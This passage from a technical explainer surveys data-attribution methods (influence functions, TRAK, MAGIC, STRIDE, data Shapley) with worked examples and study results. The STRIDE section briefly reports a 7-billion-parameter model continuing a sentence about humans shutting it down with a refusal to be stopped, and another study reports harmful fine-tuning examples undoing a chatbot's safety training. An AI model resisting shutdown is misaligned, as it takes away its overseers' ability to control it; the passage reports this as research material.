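In the five-number example, suppose training stopped at θ = 4.5 instead of 4. Removing 10 and training to the end moves θ to 2.5, a shift of −2. But training to the end with 10 still in the data would have moved θ to 4, so −0.5 of that shift comes from the additional training rather than the removal. Without damping, the PBRF puts θ at 3.125, a shift of −1.375, and the influence formula gives a shift of −1.1. The last two shifts differ only by linearization error.

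Bae and colleagues tested this on networks trained on handwritten digits by deleting 20 random training images one at a time. The table shows the rank correlations between the influence estimates and three versions of the true effect on the test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
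| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance. All the correlations for retraining from the original starting point fall within that range, while all those for the PBRF fall outside it.

This reply has largely prevailed as an account of what the formula computes. *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats that the damped Gauss–Newton version gives the exact influence for the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

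Whether the PBRF is good enough depends on the use. Bae and colleagues showed that it can identify mislabeled examples. But a writer who asks for payment, or a developer who asks whether the model would make the Moon claim without a certain blog, wants to know how a model that never trained on the document would behave. The PBRF describes the finished model after a small adjustment that preserves most of what it learned. If the blog mattered mainly by shaping early training, the adjustment would preserve that effect too, and even a perfectly computed score could miss it.

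### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, and inverting it would take around 10²⁷ operations. Scoring every document also requires computing a gradient for each one. All practical versions therefore leave out part of this computation.

Some influence-function estimates leave out parameters or documents. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which reports Anthropic's experiments on large models, computed influence for only certain layers and used a word-matching filter to choose which passages to score. The filter can exclude an influential passage that shares few words with the query.

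Others avoid storing the Hessian by approximating its product with one gradient at a time. The standard method, LiSSA, repeats a simple update that amounts to adding up a series. For a single curvature h,

1 ÷ h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

provided h is between 0 and 2. With h = 0.5 the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2. Flat directions take much longer: with h = 0.001 the answer is 1,000, but the first 100 terms add up to only 95. Stopping early thus acts as extra damping, and the whole procedure has to start again for each new query.

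K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, stores a compressed Gauss–Newton matrix. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, each weight's gradient is the weight's input multiplied by the gradient at its output. K-FAC averages the products of pairs of inputs and the products of pairs of output gradients separately, then multiplies the two averages. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block of the matrix has a trillion entries. The averages form two matrices with only a million entries each, which K-FAC can invert separately.

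K-FAC reduces computation by treating a layer's inputs and output gradients as independent. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two training examples. The input and the output gradient are both 2 on the first example and both 0 on the second. The weight's gradient is then 4 on the first and 0 on the second, so the average squared gradient, which is the curvature here, is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which are both 2, and gets 4. If the output gradients were swapped, so that the input was 2 where the output gradient was 0 and 0 where it was 2, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

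EK-FAC partly corrects this. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which requires another pass through the data. In the one-weight example it gets both answers right, because there is only one direction. In a real layer, K-FAC's directions may be wrong, and EK-FAC does not rotate them to correct the error.

DataInf, designed for fine-tuned models, inverts a damped curvature for each example and averages the inverses, instead of averaging the curvatures first and inverting once. For two examples with squared gradients of 16 and 0 and damping λ = 1, the correct inverse is 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11, but DataInf gives 0.53. With λ = 100, the two results agree to within 1%, but damping that large removes most of the curvature information.

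Low-rank projection shortens the gradients. A random projection multiplies each gradient by a matrix that reduces billions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand, approximately preserving the dot products between gradients, but it discards the curvature that links the retained directions with the rest. Another version uses Arnoldi iteration to keep the directions of greatest curvature. These directions give the best compressed copy of the Hessian, but the inverse Hessian shrinks them the most. LoGra saves time by compressing each layer's inputs and output gradients separately.

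The crudest option, gradient similarity, drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the document's gradient is (2, 1), and the query's is (2, −1). Gradient similarity gives 4 − 1 = 3, which suggests the document supports the behavior. With the inverse Hessian, the score before dividing by n is 4 ÷ 100 − 1 = −0.96, which suggests the document opposes it.

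### Whether better curvature gives better scores

If the formula's assumptions fail, a more exact Hessian might not improve the scores. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough that everything could be computed exactly. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,617 tiny images. For each setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random subsets of the training data, and computed the linear datamodeling score for each version of the Hessian.

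More exact curvature gave better scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix scored highest, followed by the version with a separate block for each layer, then EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table breaks down the total loss of accuracy from the full Hessian to K-FAC for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data. Error here means how badly the approximate inverse fails to undo the true Hessian.

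| Simplification | Share of error, 10 passes | Share of lost score, 10 passes | Share of error, 1,000 passes | Share of lost score, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

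A small error in the matrix can cause most of the loss in score. Early in training, the Gauss–Newton step accounted for less than 4% of the matrix error but more than 70% of the lost score. After long training, it had little effect, and ignoring the links between layers caused the largest loss. Hong and colleagues emphasize the last step, from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which was usually the largest source of matrix error but never accounted for more than half of the lost score in their settings.

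These were simple networks without the attention layers of a language model, and results on language models are less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues tried the eigenvalue correction on their language model but went back to plain K-FAC because the correction did not clearly help. They had compressed the gradients, which may have removed some of the detail that EK-FAC is meant to capture.

### A poor showing on fine-tuned chatbots

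In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and tested DataInf, LiSSA and gradient similarity. They compared these with a method that uses no gradients and instead looks for training examples that produce similar internal activations in the model.

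One experiment mixed 20 harmful fine-tuning examples with varying numbers of harmless ones and tested whether attribution methods could find the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. With equal numbers of each, DataInf ranked a harmful example first 92.5% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 harmless examples, its accuracy fell to 7.3%, LiSSA's to 0.3% and gradient similarity's to 0.1%. Activation similarity scored 97.7%. For one answer that gave instructions for insider trading, LiSSA and gradient similarity ranked a simple explanation of linear regression as the most influential training example.

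Retraining showed that the harmful examples mattered as a group. Llama 2 answered 0.48% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture. But if any 19 of the 20 harmful examples would have been enough to undo the model's safety training, each one has a leave-one-out effect near zero, like the two Moon blogs. That may explain some of the misses, but it hardly explains the linear regression. Activation similarity also did better when the experimenters fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected for recognizing emotions and transforming sentences.

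The most convincing of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that the Hessian contributed almost nothing. On Mistral, LiSSA and gradient similarity had identical accuracy at every mixture of harmful and harmless data. Li and colleagues argue that when the Hessian has low rank, meaning that it is flat in nearly all directions, multiplying by its damped inverse is nearly the same as multiplying by 1/λ, which leaves the ranking the same as for gradient similarity. This requires the curvature to be small compared with λ, which low rank alone does not guarantee. In a direction with a curvature of 100, for example, damping of 0.1 changes almost nothing. Li and colleagues illustrated their argument with randomly generated matrices, not the Hessian of a real model.

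They also found that the influence scores were unstable during fine-tuning, which fits the non-convergence problem. Their third explanation, that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behavior, is weaker. They base it on the finding that harmless and harmful fine-tuning each moved Llama 2's parameters by about 0.13, although only harmful fine-tuning changed its behavior much. But an influence function multiplies the shift by the query's gradient, which accounts for the shift's direction as well as its length, and two shifts of equal length can have very different effects.

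The study did not test EK-FAC, so it is evidence against three low-compute approximations used in fine-tuning, but not against all influence functions. It does show that including a Hessian in the formula does not guarantee better rankings than gradient similarity.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, get rid of the Hessian in another way. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of slightly different models around it, in which models with a lower training loss are more common. The influence of a document on the query is then the covariance between their losses across the cloud. If the models that are worse at predicting the document also tend to be worse at the query, the document gets a positive score. (Kreer and colleagues put a minus sign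 in front, following Koh and Liang.)

To sample the cloud, the program starts from the trained parameters and repeatedly takes a small training step, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back toward their starting values. At each step it records the loss on every document and every query. The localization strength controls how strong this pull is and plays the same role as λ in damping.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with no pull, the cloud is a bell curve centered at 4 with a variance of 0.2. The covariance between the losses on 10 and on the query is −1.18. The standard formula gave −1.2; the difference of 0.02 comes from curvature in the two losses, which that formula ignores. The true change was −0.375, so the correction barely helps here. The Bayesian score is still a rate of change for a tiny reduction in weight, extrapolated to full removal.

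The Bayesian method needs no inverse and works with any type of layer, while EK-FAC handles only some types. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the two methods' linear datamodeling scores matched to within the margin of error, but EK-FAC ran about five times faster. On the largest language models timed, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. That comparison used only 18 queries and 400 training passages. The gap would narrow with more queries, because EK-FAC spends most of its time on preparation that it can reuse.

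Kreer and colleagues did not check accuracy by retraining at that size. They did so for only one language model, which had 14 million parameters. The Bayesian method's best score there, after a wide search over settings, was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling language models well and expect better samplers to close it. Their conference slides still list the choice of settings as a limitation, along with a maximum size of about 3 billion parameters.

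The same three scores are also evidence about how much the Hessian helps. EK-FAC scored 0.023 higher than gradient similarity, while the standard deviation of each score was more than 0.1. In the image experiments, the methods agreed with one another within each run, but all their scores rose and fell together when the random seed changed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that this may be because either the linear datamodeling score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual training examples.

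## Predicting retrained models with datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Influence functions describe how a finished model would respond to a small adjustment. Datamodels instead predict how a model trained on different data would behave. TRAK, MAGIC and STRIDE are designed to make similar predictions with far fewer training runs.

### Learning from many retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated training as a function that takes a list of training examples and returns one number, such as the model's confidence in an answer. They approximated this function with a sum:

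predicted output = constant + total weight of the examples in the training set

Each example's weight is its attribution score. To find the weights, they drew many random subsets of the data, trained a model from scratch on each, and recorded its output on the query. They then chose the constant and weights that minimized

average of (predicted output − recorded output)² + λ × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

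The last term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a given output depends on only a few examples. Without it, a fit to 300,000 trained models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

In the example of the two Moon blogs, the chatbot makes the claim with probability 0.20 if it trained on one or both blogs and 0.05 if it trained on neither. A regression that covers all four combinations equally, has no penalty and uses the logarithm of the probability as its output gives each blog a weight of 0.69, half of their joint effect. The fitted probabilities are 0.07 with neither blog, 0.14 with one and 0.28 with both. The regression divides the credit sensibly, but it wrongly predicts that adding the second blog makes the claim more likely even when the first is already in the training data.

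In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of a collection of 50,000 small photographs. Including other subset sizes and a second collection, they trained about four million models. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train 300,000 in about a week. The same models can be reused for every query, since a new query needs only the models' outputs on it and a new regression.

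This is too expensive for large language models. Training Olmo 3 cost an estimated $2.75 million, so 300,000 runs on half the data would cost about $400 billion. Even that many runs might not be enough, because Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 77,000 times as many documents as the collection has photographs.

For the photographs, Ilyas and colleagues compared the predictions with the average output of 100 models trained on each new subset and found a correlation above 0.99. That figure pools many test photographs, and some of the correlation arises because certain photographs are easy to classify whatever the training set. But the relationship also held for the individual photographs they plotted.

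A more demanding test was to find the smallest set of training images whose removal would make the classifier misclassify a particular test photograph. For a fifth of the 300 test photographs, the datamodel found a set of fewer than 40 images, while the best competing method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the datamodel's answer for over 90% of the 300 photographs.

Subset size affects what the weights measure. A weight fitted on random halves is an example's average effect in training sets half the normal size. If ten pages repeat the Moon story, a random half of the data almost never contains exactly one of them, but a random tenth does 39% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues found that each subset size predicted some kinds of removal better than others, so no single set of weights is best.

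### How TRAK avoids the retraining

TRAK replaces the neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians have long had a good formula for how removing one data point changes a logistic regression. TRAK makes the replacement and applies this formula in five steps.

1. Measure behavior by the log-odds of the correct answer. The training loss is then log(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which is the loss that logistic regression minimizes. For text, TRAK adds up the log-odds of the separate tokens.
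2. Compute the gradient of the log-odds for every document and treat the log-odds as a straight-line function of the parameters. The gradients become the inputs to the logistic regression. This removes the need to retrain, but it ignores any way in which a document changed what the network learned to pay attention to.
3. Shorten each gradient by random projection, usually to between 4,000 and 20,000 numbers. At four bytes per number, a gradient for a billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, and a version with 4,000 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes.
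4. Score each document with a simplified version of the removal formula.
5. Repeat the calculation for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results. This reduces the noise from random seeds. It also helps with duplicates, because some of the models will have trained on only one copy or none.

The formula in step 4 is

score = (query's short gradient) × (inverse of G) × (document's short gradient) × (1 − p)

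Here p is the probability the model gives to the document's correct answer, and G is the sum, over all documents, of the outer product of the short gradient with itself. G replaces the Hessian and is easy to invert because it has only as many rows as a short gradient has entries. The factor 1 − p is small for documents the model already predicts well, so TRAK penalizes low-loss documents, as influence functions do.

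The full formula for logistic regression also weights each document's contribution to G by p(1 − p) and divides by a correction for the curvature that the removed document supplied, like the division by 0.8 in the five-number example. *TRAK* leaves out the weighting and the correction because they made little difference in its experiments.

The terms TRAK leaves out can matter in a small data set. Suppose three documents have short gradients of 2, 1 and −1 and probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the query's gradient is 1. Then G, the sum of the squared gradients, is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. TRAK gives the first document 2 ÷ 6 × 0.2 = 0.067 and the second 1 ÷ 6 × 0.5 = 0.083. Refitting this logistic regression lowers the query's log-odds by 1.10 without the first document and by 0.53 without the second, so TRAK's scores are far too small and in the wrong order. The full formula gives 1.18 and 0.68.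 In a large data set, a typical document supplies a much smaller share of the curvature, so correcting for that share usually matters less.

TRAK has an optional last step that moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. This improved its predictions in tasks with many classes but not in tasks with two. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the step left 1,000 nonzero scores per query. That is enough to find the main causes of an error, but a payment scheme using those scores would pay nothing for the other photographs.

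### TRAK's original results

TRAK, published in 2023, was much more accurate than earlier methods for the same amount of computing. On the 50,000 small photographs, it reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.355 with 100 separately trained models. The score fell only to 0.329 when the 100 models came from different stages of five training runs. TRAK with 100 models found small sets of images whose removal would change a classification about as well as a datamodel fitted to 50,000 models.

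The two methods nevertheless ranked individual images differently. Among images with a nonzero datamodel weight, the rank correlation between the datamodel weights and TRAK's scores was 0.26. Two methods can therefore be about equally good at finding which training examples to remove and still assign credit very differently.

TRAK also did well in a removal test on a language model with 300 million parameters. *TRAK* fine-tuned the model on short texts, then removed the texts that each method ranked highest for 50 facts and repeated the fine-tuning. Removing TRAK's choices reduced accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and only 12% for the texts that the benchmark listed as stating the facts. The model could apparently learn a fact from texts that never state it, perhaps by combining other facts or copying a sentence pattern. For instance, a text saying that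 someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help a model work out that someone from Korea is Korean.

### Inaccurate scores that still separate strong from weak

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each of TRAK's approximations adds in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They found that the scores can be far from the true effects and can rank documents in the wrong order, but that documents with a strong influence usually score well above those with a weak one.

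The analysis compares two extreme cases. The query is either identical to a training document, whose influence should then be large, or unrelated to the training set. The table shows how the size of the influence in each case grows with the number of training documents, n, when the model has d parameters and TRAK shortens each gradient to k numbers. B is the length of the true parameter vector, which the theory assumes to be large. The entries omit constants and slowly growing factors.

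| Quantity | Query identical to the document | Query unrelated to the document |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | B² ÷ n | B ÷ n |
| Error from the straight-line approximation | B² ÷ n | B ÷ n |
| Error from the removal formula | B² ÷ n^1.5 | B ÷ n^1.5 |
| Size of the score after shortening the gradients | (B² ÷ n) × (k ÷ d) | (B ÷ n) × √(k ÷ d) |

The straight-line approximation can produce an error as large as the effect it estimates. But for an unrelated document, both the effect and the error are small, so the error cannot raise that document's score to the level of an identical document's. The full removal formula adds almost no error.

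Shortening the gradients is riskier because it shrinks the large scores more than the small ones. The ratio of the two entries in the last row is about B × √(k ÷ d). If B is 20, an identical document scores about 20 times as high as an unrelated one with full-length gradients. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions reduces the ratio to 10, and keeping one in 400 reduces it to 1, so the two documents score about the same. For the ratio to stay well above 1, k must be much larger than d ÷ B².

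Tong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th-percentile score among the identical pairs by the 95th-percentile score among the unrelated pairs. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated documents outrank some identical ones. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects, 1.42 when they kept 75% of the dimensions, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

Real cases fall between these extremes, such as a travel blog that is related to the chatbot's answer but not a copy of it. Under mild conditions, a document's influence is proportional to its correlation with the query, so TRAK can still pick out the blog if the correlation is strong enough.

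The proofs require fewer parameters than training examples, a loss with a single well-defined minimum near the trained parameters, and smooth model outputs. The larger Olmo 3 model has about eight times as many parameters as pretraining documents, so it doesn't meet the first condition if each document counts as one example. Tong and colleagues found similar behavior in an experiment on real photographs, but their analysis of models with more parameters than examples is only preliminary. For now, their results support using TRAK to list training examples that may have influenced an output, but are a poor basis for dividing money in proportion to its scores.

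### Following the training run

TRAK and influence functions mostly look at finished models. Another family of methods follows a document's effect from the update in which the model trained on it to the end of the run. The simplest is TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. It goes through the saved checkpoints and adds up

step size × (query's gradient) · (document's gradient)

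with both gradients taken at the same checkpoint. Each term estimates how much one training step on the document would have lowered the loss on the query at that moment. TracIn needs no Hessian and no retraining, but it leaves out how later updates respond to the change.

A run with two updates shows why that matters. Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, which is also its prediction. It starts at 0, and with a step size of 0.5 each update moves it halfway to the number it trains on. It trains first on 10, which moves it to 5, and then on 2, which moves it to 3.5. TracIn credits each number with the movement at its own update, so it gives 5 to the 10 and −1.5 to the 2. Without the update on 10, the model would have ended at 1, so the true effect of the 10 is 2.5, because the second update undid half of the movement from the first.

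Unrolling corrects for this by carrying each change forward. After every later update, it multiplies the remaining effect by

1 − step size × curvature

The curvature is 1 in the example, so the factor is 0.5 and the first number's effect shrinks from 5 to the correct 2.5. In a real network, the curvature is a Hessian that changes at every update, and multiplying by thousands of Hessians takes a lot of computation. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each, so one formula per segment replaces the series of multiplications. The result is less exact, especially where training changes the model quickly.

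TracIn's omissions seem serious in practice. *TRAK* found no correlation between TracIn's scores and datamodel weights on the small photographs. In a separate experiment with a model that matches images to captions, removing the training examples TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

### MAGIC: differentiating through training

MAGIC carries out the unrolling exactly. It gives every document a weight of 1, which multiplies the document's loss in each update. Because the weights affect every update, the finished model's loss on the query depends on all of them, and calculus gives the rate at which it changes with each one. *MAGIC* computes these rates by working backward:

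1. Start with the query's gradient at the final parameters.
2. Go back one update and calculate how the result depends on the weights of the documents in that batch. Add this to those documents' totals.
3. Calculate how the result depends on the parameters as they stood before the update.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of training.

Each backward step uses the parameters from the corresponding point in the training run. Saving the parameters from every step would take too much storage, so MAGIC saves them at a few steps and recomputes the rest as needed.

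In the two-update example, MAGIC gives 2.5 to the first number and −1.5 to the second. Each score exactly matches the effect of removing that number alone. If both are removed, subtracting both scores predicts a final value of 3.5 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, but a model that trains on nothing stays at 0. The prediction is wrong because the derivatives, though exact, don't capture how documents interact.

MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when only a little data is removed. *MAGIC* removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained with the same seed, and compared predicted and actual losses. For a classifier of small photographs, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions and answers, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions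 became less accurate as more data was removed, up to the maximum of 20% tested. MAGIC also predicted the approximate size of the changes in loss, which a payment scheme would need, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

These comparisons somewhat favor MAGIC because they test predictions about one model with a fixed seed, while TRAK and EK-FAC aim to predict the average across seeds. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds can estimate that average too, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of seeds.

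MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much computing as the original run. For a small image classifier, that pass takes about 15 minutes, and MAGIC is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single query. For a model that cost $2.75 million to train, each query would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computing once and can then handle many queries with little extra computing.

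The method also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in a document's weight must not make the derivative change erratically. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One simple fix is to train normally for a few hundred updates and apply MAGIC only to the rest of training. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the documents in those first updates, so this fix suits studies of fine-tuning better than studies of pretraining.

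### Why these methods go wrong

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where methods that unroll training lose accuracy. They judged these methods against the result of repeating a run with one document missing from a single update and everything else unchanged. This test is narrower than leave-one-out, which removes the document from every update that used it.

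The largest easily avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, as in the two-update example. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Removing a document therefore changes the running averages as well as the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the unrolling formula that tracks these changes. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and true effects for some of their models, all trained with AdamW.

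| Model | Step size | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
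| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped every time, but the scores often remained poor when the steps were large. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as a linear function of the change. That error grows with the step size and accumulates over the updates after the document appears. Differences in rounding and hardware contributed little.

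For a developer tracing the Moon claim, scores are therefore most reliable for documents from late in a run with small steps. Fine-tuning often fits that description. Pretraining is harder, because months of later updates separate a document seen in the first week from the finished model. Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger than the Llama model, so it is unknown how fast the error would build up over a full pretraining run.

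They also found a way to estimate the error in each document's score without retraining. In tests on handwritten digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. An investigator could use these estimates to set aside scores that are probably wrong before accusing anyone.

The study did not examine MAGIC, which avoids the AdamW problem by differentiating the actual optimizer's updates. But MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in a training example's weight to the example's complete removal. Its much higher scores are probably partly due to the smooth training runs it requires.

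### STRIDE: simulating the subsets

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of datamodels but simulates the retrained models instead of training them. It assigns each document to several overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small add-on to the finished model that uses the model's internal activations to adjust its predictions. It trains each add-on to improve predictions on documents in its subset and leave predictions on other documents unchanged. A further term in the training objective encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

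To attribute an output, STRIDE applies each add-on in turn and records how much the loss on the query falls. It then fits document scores to these changes, using the same kind of penalized regression as datamodels. Because there are far more documents than subsets, many different sets of scores would fit, and the penalty selects one in which nearly all scores are zero. Dagli and colleagues prove that this recovers the right scores if effects are additive, only a few documents matter, and the subsets overlap in a suitable way. With 11.4 million documents of which 50 matter, the number of subsets needed in theory is on the order of 600, and they used 1,000.

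For a language model with 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE scored the training data for 500 queries in 9.9 hours on one processor. Dagli and colleagues estimate from partial runs that LoGra would have taken 52 hours and AirRep, a method that learns to compare texts, 116 hours.

STRIDE's accuracy is less impressive. Across four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, its linear datamodeling scores were between 0.158 and 0.179. These were the best in the comparison, but AirRep scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models, and a simple word-matching method scored about 0.09. In a tail-patch test, training on STRIDE's top documents had almost the same effect as training on random ones. The difference in log-probability ranged from −0.0125 to 0.0055, with no consistent direction.

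One reason may be that the simulated models are not close enough to real ones. Dagli and colleagues say the add-ons are fitted to the results of retraining, but the training procedure they describe uses no retrained models. An add-on learns to make a subset's documents more predictable, which may differ from what training on those documents did to the original model.

The sparse scores also limit what STRIDE can be used for. In the pretraining experiments, a typical query gave nonzero scores to about 55 documents out of more than a million. If influence is spread thinly over many documents, as Anthropic found, most contributors would get no credit. The documents that do get credit are not always plausible influences either. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model was given a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and continued it with a refusal to be stopped. One of the documents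 STRIDE scored as most influential was advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown.

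## Dividing value among documents with data Shapley

Datamodels and TRAK are designed to produce scores that predict how a retrained model would behave. Data Shapley instead takes the total value that a model got from its training set and divides it among the documents, using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

### The formula and its fairness conditions

Let v(S) be the value of a model trained on a set of documents S, on a scale where a model with no training data has a value of zero. The value can be any number that describes the model, such as its accuracy on a test or the log-probability it gives the Moon claim.

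Now put the documents in a random order and add them to the training set one at a time. A document's gain is the rise in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. The same average can be written as a sum over sets:

Shapley value of z = (1 ÷ n) × sum over S of [v(S with z) − v(S)] ÷ (number of sets the size of S)

Here n is the number of documents, and S ranges over every set of documents that excludes z, including the empty set. The formula averages the gain from adding z over all sets of each size, then averages those results across sizes. The leave-one-out effect uses only the gain from adding z to the largest set.

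Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the documents' values add up to the value of the full training set.
- Symmetry: two documents that add the same amount to every set of other documents get the same value.
- Null player: a document that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two measures, such as scores on two queries, a document's value is the sum of its values under each.

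The proof starts with a value function that equals 1 if every document in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Documents outside the group are null players, so they get nothing, and by symmetry and efficiency the members share the 1 equally. Every other value function is a sum of multiples of functions like this, so additivity determines each document's share for those too.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the rule to training data. They listed only the last three conditions, and their claim that any rule meeting them must be Shapley's, up to a constant factor, is not quite right, because leave-one-out effects also meet all three. Deng and colleagues place both rules in a larger family, the semivalues, whose members need not satisfy efficiency. So the argument for preferring Shapley values to leave-one-out effects depends on wanting the values to add up to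 the total.

### Three documents and a copy

Suppose documents A and A′ state the same fact, which is worth 1 if the model trains on either or both. Document B states something else and always adds 0.5, so the full set is worth 1.5.

The leave-one-out effects are 0 for A, 0 for A′ and 0.5 for B. They sum to 0.5, which leaves two-thirds of the value unassigned. Under Shapley's rule, A adds 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before A′ and 0 in the other half, so A and A′ get 0.5 each. B also gets 0.5, and the three values sum to the full 1.5.

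If a third copy of A, called A″, is added, each copy is worth 0.33, because a copy gains 1 only if it comes first of the three. B keeps its 0.5. If the owner of A made the extra copy, that owner's share rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the share of the owner of A′ drops from 0.5 to 0.33. With nine copies against one, the shares would be 0.9 and 0.1. Copying increases an owner's share only if someone else has the same fact, because a sole source gets 1 in total no matter how many copies it publishes.

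A publisher can also gain by splitting its documents between companies, for the same reason. If the scheme counts each publisher as a single player, a publisher that owns both A and A″ gets 0.5. If it moves A″ to a second company, the two companies together get 0.67. Lee, Liu and colleagues call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* and propose a rule for valuing groups that removes the incentive. Valuing every document separately would also make company structure irrelevant, but the publisher would then get 0.67 just for holding two copies. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* that contributors can also inflate their payments by subtly altering their data.

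### Computing the values by retraining

An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible subset of the data. For 1,000 documents, that is about 10³⁰¹ models.

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the program trains a model on the first document, then on the first two, and so on, recording each document's gain. Ghorbani and Zou added truncation, which counts the remaining gains in an order as zero once the model's performance is within a small tolerance of the full model's. In the order A, B, A′, the value reaches 1.5 after two documents, so the program doesn't need to train on the third.

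Truncation saves a lot of computation because late additions to a large training set usually change little. It also introduces bias, since many gains too small to detect individually can add up to a substantial amount. Sampling causes another problem for a payment scheme, because with a finite number of orders, two identical documents usually get slightly different estimates, and symmetry holds only on average.

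Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on small models. In three experiments, they mislabeled between 10% and 20% of 1,000 to 3,000 training examples, then inspected examples from the lowest value upward. They found the errors with fewer inspections when they ranked examples by Shapley value than by leave-one-out effect, which did about as well as random inspection in two of the three experiments. In another experiment, they collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions with an image search and valued each by its contribution to a classifier's performance on 400 expert-labeled images. After they removed the pictures with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values, accuracy on separate expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

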